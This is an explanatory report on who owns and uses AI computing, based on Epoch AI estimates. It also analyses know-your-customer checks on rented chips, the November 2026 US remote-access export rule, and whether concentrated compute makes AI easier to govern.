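Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. By the same estimates, Google owned the most, with a quarter of the total, or about five million H100 equivalents, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

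The hyperscalers bought only about half of Nvidia's AI chips in those years. Their share of all computing is higher mainly because Google and Amazon design their own chips. Google's TPUs alone came to almost four million H100 equivalents.

These figures rely on a good deal of judgement. Nvidia does not publish who bought what, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips it sold. It then estimates the share bought by large cloud companies from Nvidia's occasional statements, and uses analysts' estimates to divide that share among the individual firms. One analyst firm, Omdia, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. Epoch AI checks the results against each company's capital spending. For 2025, keeping Meta's share of Nvidia's sales at 11 per cent would have implied that Meta was spending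 a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent.

The totals are uncertain. The estimate for Google's TPUs, for example, ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. An error of that size could not overturn the finding that five companies own most of the supply, but it could explain part of the rise from 63 to 71 per cent. The totals include some chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and exclude smuggled chips, which other researchers estimate at more than 100,000 for China in 2024.

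### Who uses them

Hyperscalers rent many of their chips to others, so Epoch AI also estimates who uses the chips. Its September 2026 figures cover research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure. SpaceXAI was formerly xAI.

| Laboratory | Median, millions of H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
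| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip stock and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A power figure in an OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip stock and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The size of its own data centres |

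The chip estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia had been selling, and used each model's power consumption to convert that figure into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million chips, very close to the power-based estimate. The two methods disagreed for the end of 2024, when the bill implied 506,000 chips and the power figure 384,000. There is also a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI's power figure included cooling and other overheads, which would lower the power-based estimate.

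Anthropic's figure is less certain because it depends on a competitor's memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. This mismatch may be because Anthropic's spending rose late in the year or because its Google and Amazon chips are cheaper. A total of around a million H100 equivalents is at least plausible, since one campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000.

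The researchers had to estimate DeepMind's share of Google's computing. About half of that computing serves Google's cloud business. They guessed that DeepMind's models use 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other, or 46 per cent overall. The split of Meta's computing between its AI laboratory and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements is also a guess, which Epoch AI calls "pretty rough". Either laboratory could have had more computing than OpenAI or considerably less than Anthropic.

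The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five laboratories used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51 per cent, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. So the five probably used less than half, as Epoch AI concluded. The other chips ran freely downloadable models and recommendation systems, generated images and video, and served developers outside the top five.

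### How two laboratories could absorb most of the supply

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, but their computing capacity has been growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that, roughly quadrupling each year. The world's total only tripled in 2025.

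Suppose two developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 27 per cent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three and 84 after five.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. The two laboratories may have started nearer 15 per cent, in which case the same growth would leave them at 63 per cent after five years. If they started at 20 per cent but their computing grew only 3.5-fold a year, they would reach 43 per cent. The latest evidence on growth is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending understates growth in computing, because each dollar buys more computing every year.

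The two would also have to take chips from other customers, who have reserved much of today's supply under long contracts. Once a laboratory uses most of the world's computing, it can quadruple its own only if the world's total nearly quadruples too. Epoch AI calculates that this would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. It thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

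Other users' computing can grow even as their share shrinks. In the example that ends at 84 per cent, it grows about 2.2-fold a year on average, which would make a run of 10^26 easier for them every year. But the largest runs have been growing fivefold a year, so a developer whose supply only doubled would fall further behind the frontier each year.

### Counting the developers

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The 33 came from only twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative.

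Forecasters expect the number of models above any fixed compute threshold to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gave a more conservative forecast, with a median of 81 by the end of 2028. The twelve developers had produced an average of almost three large models each by 2025. If that average held, 30 models would mean about eleven developers, and the range of scenarios would mean 4 to 29.

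*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time, with little change over the years. If each developer has three such models, that is about five developers. The ratio is rough, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the chip data.

| Developer | Main source of chips | One run of 10^26 | Programme around a run of 10^27 |
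|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent's TPUs and GPUs | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others | Yes | Yes |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Its parent's purchases and some rented capacity | Yes | Probably |
| SpaceXAI | Its own data centres | Yes | Borderline |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Their own purchases or production | Yes | Only at their customers' expense |
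| Largest Chinese developers | Huawei chips, Nvidia chips made for China, rental abroad | Very probably | Doubtful |
| Mistral | Rental and AMP's shared pool | Within reach | No |
| Sarvam | India's subsidised rental programme | No | No |

The judgements in the last two columns are based on the chip estimates and the requirement of about 540,000 H100 equivalents, not on company announcements.

China's position shows why the two columns need to be separate. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents, or about a million, which is less than the median estimate for Anthropic alone. A company with a third of those chips could complete a run of 10^27 in a little over three months, but it would have far too few left for research and customers. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so their true position in 2025 was somewhat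 better. The 880,000 chips that Washington has approved for sale would almost double China's stock at that date.

China's own chips help less than its companies would like. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, or about 78,000 H100 equivalents based on Colossus 2's capacity in August. If Huawei's chips achieve the same share of their peak speed as Nvidia's, the data centre could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in six weeks, but a run of 10^27 would take 14 months.

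Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* used Epoch AI's database to show that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute of frontier models. The leading exception is France's Mistral. Its 2024 model, Mistral Large 2, took about as much compute as GPT-4, so a run of 10^26 operations would be five times larger. AMP, a shared compute grid with Mistral as a founding member, expected to have about 240,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. A tenth of that pool could finish a 10^26 run in four and a half months. The entire pool could finish a run of 10^27 operations in the same time, but the other members would have to stop their own work.

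At least one newcomer has had enough money to reach frontier scale. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 its Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's database trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. xAI bought its own chips and quickly built its own data centre, so it depended on Nvidia's allocation but not on a cloud provider. Inflection started similarly, with investment from Nvidia and 22,000 H100s. Those chips could have finished a 10^26 run in five months, but Inflection only passed 10^25. It had no large business to fund further runs. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing for the frontier.

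### Cases that strain the count

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less computing than any developer there. It reported that the final training run for its V3 model in late 2024 used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, for about two months. By the formula, that is 3.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 and GPT-4o performed about equally well on many tests, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier.

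DeepSeek said that run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Part of its advantage came from arriving later, since methods improve and a given level of ability takes less computing each year. DeepSeek therefore shows that a developer can match a recent frontier model without frontier scale, which is different from training the next one. The table above leaves out several companies that can offer models nearly as good as the best some months later.

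Developers that copy the leaders still need to do research. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from what larger laboratories publish. Those laboratories can also copy MiniMax and Zhipu, especially when the two companies' models are free to download.

A developer can also release a leading model without crossing the legal threshold of 10^26 operations. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a statement that Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, as trained with fewer operations than that, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse that. A list of only those developers whose latest model exceeded 10^26 operations would have dropped Anthropic and OpenAI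 for a while, though both clearly belonged in any count of frontier developers.

Outsiders often cannot tell which side of the line a model is on. When a developer reveals nothing, Epoch AI infers the training compute from the model's test scores. In trials on models with known figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, and an average error in either direction would put the true figure at 2.9 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^26. In the same trials, the method wrongly placed Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the European threshold.

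Having the chips does not guarantee the best model. Between June 2025 and June 2026, only three developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had models that set new records on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Meta and SpaceXAI set none, though each had more than half a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

SpaceXAI is the hardest developer to classify, because Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which the coding company Cursor also uses. If SpaceXAI kept half of Colossus 2 in August, it had about 556,000 H100 equivalents there, slightly more than the 540,000 that a programme around a run of 10^27 seems to need. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 1.8 million by early 2027. SpaceXAI could also regain some 300,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1 by ending Anthropic's lease, which either side can do on 90 days' notice.

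## Knowing the customer behind a rented chip

Estimates of Chinese developers' computing power are uncertain partly because few outsiders know how many chips they rent abroad. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimated that 32 per cent of running data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. No public data exist, so she counted only the owners and tenants she could identify. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent.

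Sellers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks, either by obligation or by choice, to find out who a customer is and what a purchase is for. Banks have done these checks for decades, but they are harder for chips because several companies often stand between the chipmaker and the person whose program runs on the chip.

### What each company in the chain can see

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 1,000 GB300s for three months and has a subsidiary in Singapore approach a broker. The broker rents the chips from a Malaysian neocloud, which keeps its servers in another company's building in Johor.

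Nvidia knows how many chips it allocated to the neocloud. It has also begun demanding customer lists, and the neocloud's list would name the broker. The server maker has a delivery address. The landlord can tell that the room draws about two megawatts. The neocloud can see how many chips the user runs, for how long, and from which internet addresses, although a user can easily route a connection through another country. The broker has the subsidiary's name but may never have looked up who owns it, so all five companies could honestly report that they had no customer in China.

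| Company | User's identity | Location | Chips and length of use | Content of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its buyer, and any tenants the buyer names | Where the buyer plans to install the chips | Number sold | Nothing |
| Server maker | The buyer | Delivery address | Number shipped | Nothing |
| Landlord | The company renting the space | The building | A rough guess from electricity use | Nothing |
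| Cloud | The account holder, who may be a broker | The chips, but only an internet address for the user | Exact | Very little |
| Broker | Its own customer | The cloud's site | What the contract states | Very little |

Large tenants often rent whole servers and install their own software, so a cloud provider would have to break into its customer's machines to read the data. It can still tell roughly what kind of work they are doing from the outside. Training keeps all the chips busy day and night, with heavy traffic among them and little to the internet, while inference is busiest when users are awake. The provider can also calculate the maximum size of a training run. In three months, 1,000 GB300s would do about 7 × 10^24 operations at 35 per cent of peak speed, and at most 2 × 10^25 at full speed.

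### The case for checks by clouds

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, argues that computing providers should help regulate AI by securing the systems they host, keeping records for governments, verifying what large customers are doing, and cutting off customers who break the rules. It also argues that providers already have most of the information they need to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computing the training used, without reading confidential data.

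Renting also leaves the owner in control of the chip. A cloud provider can close an account within hours, whereas a chip that has been sold can end up anywhere. A training run of 10^26 operations takes at least 12,000 H100s for nine months, so a duty to identify customers that is aimed at frontier training could exempt nearly all of a cloud's customers.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and IP addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreigner used their servers to train a large model that could help with hacking. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which called for these reports, provisionally set the threshold for such models at 10^26 operations on a cluster capable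 of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

The department took comments until the end of April 2024. It had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, removing the basis for the reporting duty. The identity checks rested on a separate order, which Trump had signed in 2021 and left in place. The Remote Access Security Act would bring some foreign use of American-hosted chips under export law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering the bill in February 2026 and predicts that it would require more KYC-style checks.

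Until then, export law had hardly applied to renting chips. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Since November 2023, a Chinese company had needed a licence to receive advanced chips even at a branch in Singapore, but it could rent thousands of them in Johor. The Financial Times found in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models this way, according to the Korean news report *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

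### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. It did not ask for comments beforehand but will accept them until 19 January 2027. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

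Some news reports confused the remote-access licence requirement, which depends on who will use the chips, with the separate five-country requirement, which depends on where the chips are going.

A company needs a remote-access licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to firms from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A firm counts as Chinese if its head office or its ultimate parent's head office is in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would count. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge each application on its merits, whereas it presumes it will refuse Chinese companies that want to own H200s abroad.

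In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a duty of "robust due diligence". Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must look for direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries.

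BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so a cloud cannot stay under the limit by spreading its Chinese customers across them. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. If three linked sites each rented 300 H100s to Chinese firms, each would supply about 4.7 million TPP, but the total would be 14.2 million and the cloud would need a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators of several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from their other machines.

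The requirement also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying Chinese firms above the limit, its owner or operator has to get a licence, even if someone else bought the chips. BIS does not apply its usual allowance for foreign products with a small amount of American content here, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement.

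Data centres that already served such firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat of getting no more Nvidia chips is severe for a cloud that plans to grow, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

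The five-country licence covers advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will reach forbidden buyers. A draft that The Information described days earlier also listed Norway and South Africa, according to 황. Buyers with an American head office or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

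Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers, are exempt from the remote-access licence. ByteDance could therefore rent any number of chips to choose videos, but not to train a language model. Both jobs can run on the same chips, so a developer with permission for one could switch to the other without telling the cloud provider, which would have to detect the change itself.

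| Invented case | Remote-access licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud buys GB300s for Malaysian start-ups | No | Yes |
| An American cloud does the same in Malaysia | No | No, if the seller files reports |
| The American cloud rents 5,000 of those chips to a Chinese developer | Yes | No, if the seller files reports |
| A Finnish data centre buys 1,000 H100s to train a Chinese firm's language model | Yes | No |
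| The Finnish data centre uses them for the firm's shopping recommendations | No | No |
| A Thai cloud buys 500 H100s to rent to a Chinese firm | No | Yes |

The rule governs chips that leave the United States, so it appears not to cover a Chinese firm that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close that gap. BIS also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in the affected countries to convince a foreign factory that their order is not for restricted AI chips.

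### How small the limit is

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals the computing power of about 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each, or about 300 GB300s. Those GB300s would together draw around 0.6 megawatts. Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects would draw an average of about 200 megawatts each at full demand, according to figures in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Garcia Herrero thinks the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre with a Chinese customer. Biden's provisional threshold for reports on foreign customers was more than 130 times higher.

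The limit is far below frontier scale. At 35 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take nearly 12 years to do 10^26 operations, though they could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and a few hundred chips can serve many users. The limit is therefore reasonable for stopping a capable Chinese developer from training a strong model abroad, but it also covers many customers who could never train a model near the frontier.

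### What the rule did to the market

According to 황, Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese clouds and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia chips in foreign data centres before the rule came out. Within ten days, Asian owners were looking for customers elsewhere. Ronit Jain runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for chip time. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), he said that neoclouds serving Tencent and other Chinese companies had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". He named no buyers or sellers. Liquid Compute's index put the B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7 per cent. It had been $4.55 a year earlier.

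The rule can explain only part of that fall, because borrowing had become more expensive and rents were already under pressure. Chips are also scarcer in some places than in others. New B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, and a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. At $7.19 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server earns about $504,000 a year, so a buyer at the top Shenzhen price was paying nearly seven years' rent. That gives smugglers a strong incentive, which tighter rules on renting will probably increase.

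Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data-centre business, fell as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Singapore's government said it was studying the details of the rule. Lenders now have to ask who the tenants are. DayOne, a Singapore operator, earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believed to be ByteDance. It had just raised about $3.67 billion to expand in Johor. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity customers had signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen".

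Customers in the United States and Europe gained in the short run, because chips that Chinese firms had been renting became available again. The American exemption could also change who owns data centres in the region. An American cloud company can bring chips into Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for one.

### Limits set by Nvidia and its distributors

Nvidia refuses to supply cloud providers that rent more than half of their capacity to Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report summarised by ServerNews. Some distributors set stricter terms.

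Nvidia's limit is a share of the cloud's business, while BIS set a fixed amount, so the two limits restrict different companies. A cloud with 100,000 H100s could rent 50,000 of them to Chinese firms without breaking Nvidia's limit, even though that is more than 65 times the amount at which BIS requires a licence. A cloud with 1,000 H100s that rented 700 to Chinese firms would break Nvidia's limit but stay under BIS's. The number of chips matters far more than the share for training large models, so BIS's measure suits its purpose better. Nvidia's limit mainly keeps Nvidia from depending on clouds that a change in American policy could ruin.

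Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the main case against relying on a seller's own checks. It reportedly bought $12 billion of Nvidia chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American officials suspect that some of them went on to China, and Singapore is investigating too. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the remote-access rule came out, after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, as Stan reported in the article on the rule. He has since returned. Nobody has shown that the affair affected any sale, but when a company checks its own customers, no outsider is there to deal with such a conflict of interest.

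Government checks also came late. The United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist only on 24 November, because of a "significant risk" that they were diverting chips. Malaysia then told its data centres not to host or serve the seven companies.

| | BIS licences | Nvidia's and distributors' limits |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any foreign data centre with advanced American chips and large customers from listed countries | Any cloud that wants more chips from that seller, including small ones |
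| Incentive | BIS loses no money by refusing, but trade talks can affect its decisions | The seller loses revenue by refusing, and risks penalties and political trouble by not refusing |
| Appeal | An applicant can appeal within BIS, and anyone can comment on the rule | None, except to buy elsewhere |
| Secrecy | Published rules, confidential licence decisions | Unwritten rules, confidential decisions |

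Private limits on chip sales can change within days, and a distributor may know from past dealings that a buyer is a front. But these limits are easier to use for other purposes. A cloud provider that Nvidia refuses to supply cannot tell whether it was refused for having too many Chinese tenants or for buying too many AMD chips.

### Which channels reveal the user

Each way of allocating chips leaves a different record of who uses them.

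| Channel | Is the end user easier to know? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's allocations to neoclouds | Easier | Neoclouds must now name their tenants |
| Backstops | Easier | Nvidia takes a share of rents above a floor, so it has a reason to follow them |
| Investors' clusters | Easier for the fund, harder for the cloud | The fund owns part of the start-up, but the cloud may deal only with the fund |
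| Cloud credits | Easier | An accelerator or a venture fund vouches for the start-up |
| Partnerships with laboratories | Easiest | The cloud sees its partner's computing plans for years ahead |
| Government purchases | Mixed | Officials approve subsidised users, but state-backed companies may keep paying tenants' names private |
| Brokers and exchanges | Harder | Customers can resell chip time, and the cloud may know only the broker |
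| Hourly rental | Harder | The cloud often has little more than an account and a payment card |

Selling chips through relationships makes them hard for newcomers to get, but it also makes users easy to identify. An anonymous hourly market would have suited Eric Jonas, who wanted 64 GPUs for six hours, but it would also suit a front company. An exchange could reduce this conflict by checking each member once, when it joins, and requiring members to resell chip time only to other members. Stock exchanges and banks work roughly this way. Ornn, which lets buyers sublet their chips, would be a natural place to try it.

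The new rule has made a backstop less useful. Firmus is not American, and the GPUs that Nvidia is backing for it are bound for Indonesia, one of the five countries, so the chips now appear to need a licence. Nvidia's guarantee can help persuade a lender, but BIS would still have to approve the export.

### Objections to checking customers

Checks add proportionally more to the bills of small customers. Suppose a proper search of a company's ownership costs $1,000. Jonas's job would have cost about $900 at the H100 rent of March 2026, so the search would more than double the price. A tenant with 760 H100s pays about $15.6 million a year, and even a $50,000 investigation would add only 0.3 per cent. The burden therefore depends mostly on where a government sets the threshold. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, warned that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably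 also limit AI development in the United States. That warning applies better to a duty on every American cloud than to the November rule, whose costs fall mostly on foreign data centres and their lenders.

Privacy is a more serious problem for the customer. A competitor could use a list of who rents how many chips, and for how long, to work out when a developer is about to train its next model. Many clouds, including SpaceX, also build models themselves. A cloud can check ownership without looking inside anyone's servers, and it could keep the records itself and report only the largest tenants to a government. But the recommender exemption depends on what the chips are used for, so a data centre that relies on it has to trust its tenant's word or look more closely than most tenants would like.

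Buyers have long used shell companies to get around export controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented A100s through third parties, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, was accused of using intermediaries to buy banned parts. BIS's test of the ultimate parent catches an openly owned subsidiary but not a company whose real owner has a friend or lawyer pose as the owner. But renting 10,000 H100s costs about $200 million a year, and a two-year-old company with no products and that much cash should attract questions.

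A customer could also split its order among several shell companies, each renting too few chips to trigger a check. This works poorly for training. A developer that wanted 12,000 H100s for one run would need 16 shells with 750 chips each, and the cloud would see 16 supposedly unrelated tenants exchanging data at every training step. Splitting works well for inference, because the servers don't need to exchange data with each other and can be rented from different clouds. Checks by clouds are therefore much better at detecting a large training run than at preventing someone from running a finished model.

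Customers may go to suppliers that ask fewer questions. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips make up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026, with two-thirds of the overseas demand going to South-east Asia. Chinese chips cannot quickly replace them. She puts leading models from Huawei and Cambricon 55 to 75 per cent below the H100. The rule applies everywhere, so moving to data centres in Europe or Japan would not avoid it. Nearly all competitive chips from other companies also fall under American export law.

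A tenant that wants to avoid questions is therefore most likely to end up renting from a cloud provider that already has its chips and plans to buy no more. Such a provider can ignore Nvidia's customer lists. It also loses little by ignoring the February deadline, unless its own government steps in, as Malaysia's did over Megaspeed. How many tenants need to avoid questions will depend on how many licences BIS grants, which may change with the trade talks between Washington and Beijing, whose current truce ends on 10 January 2027.

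## Does concentrated allocation make AI easier to govern?

Governments that ask who rents AI chips usually have a larger aim. Compute-based governance means using control over AI chips, or information about them, to oversee who develops AI and how. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the main case for it:

1. Frontier models need very large amounts of computing.
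2. Governments can detect, count and withhold chips.
3. Few firms make, own and rent them.
4. A regulator can therefore see and limit frontier development through those few firms.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" contrasts chips with the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public, and the American government failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. But a chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. The paper estimates that only about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, so rules for these chips need not affect phones or laptops. Five of the paper's nineteen authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and the group disagreed about which measures would be desirable.

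The argument that concentrated allocation makes AI easier to govern depends on having few chip suppliers, but not on having few developers or a chip shortage. A regulator with good records from ten chip owners could keep track of fifty developers. A ban on serving a particular customer works even when chips are plentiful, as long as every seller obeys it.

### Cheaper training

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development.

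Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, which would take the original Andromeda cluster 3.6 years. At the slowest of those rates, a developer could train an equally able model two years from now with about 10^25 operations, which would take Andromeda five months. At the fastest rate, Andromeda could train an equally able model in three weeks just one year from now. A legal threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would miss both runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

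Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency helps the leaders too. If larger runs keep producing better models, the best model of any year will still come from one of the few developers with the most chips. This is a good answer for dangers that appear first at the frontier, but a weaker one for a danger that arises at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a pathogen, because others will eventually reach the same level and controls on chips can only delay them. If the leaders need 10^27 operations to reach a dangerous ability and a small group can manage 10^25, the group is about four years behind at the slowest rate of progress and less than 14 months behind at the fastest. Cheaper chips would shorten both delays.

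### Diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage itself will shrink. They measure a model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. In the formula they use, C is the training compute:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss can never fall below 1.7, and each further improvement takes far more computing than the last. Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who both start with $1,000. One keeps the same budget, while the other spends about 3.6 times as much every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods. Their formula gives these gaps:

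| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year ten. If this is right, limiting access to large clusters would not keep powerful models scarce for long.

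The result depends on how one measures the gap. Counting only the avoidable loss, the part above 1.7, the small developer's loss is 1.8 times the leader's after three years and seven times after ten, so the gap keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in overall loss can reflect a large difference in ability because, for example, only a few words in a large text depend on knowing arithmetic. They are also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trying tasks and receiving scores, or to contests where a small edge wins most of the time.

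The evidence is mixed on whether cheaper models are catching up with the best. On a standard knowledge test, the best of the models that were cheap to run had nearly caught up with the best overall. But in a comparison that used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing. More people could afford to run good models, but this does not show that more people could train them.

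### More computing per answer

A developer can also improve a model's answers without extra training by letting it work longer on each one, which *Beyond Training* (2026) treats as a separate weakness of training thresholds. Gundlach and colleagues use a simple model in which halving the computing used for training and doubling the computing used per answer, or the reverse, leaves performance unchanged. On that assumption, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 by using ten times as much computing per answer. A company with a million customers would need the extra computing for every request, and so would need a large data centre that a regulator could find, but someone who wanted a single dangerous answer would need it only once.

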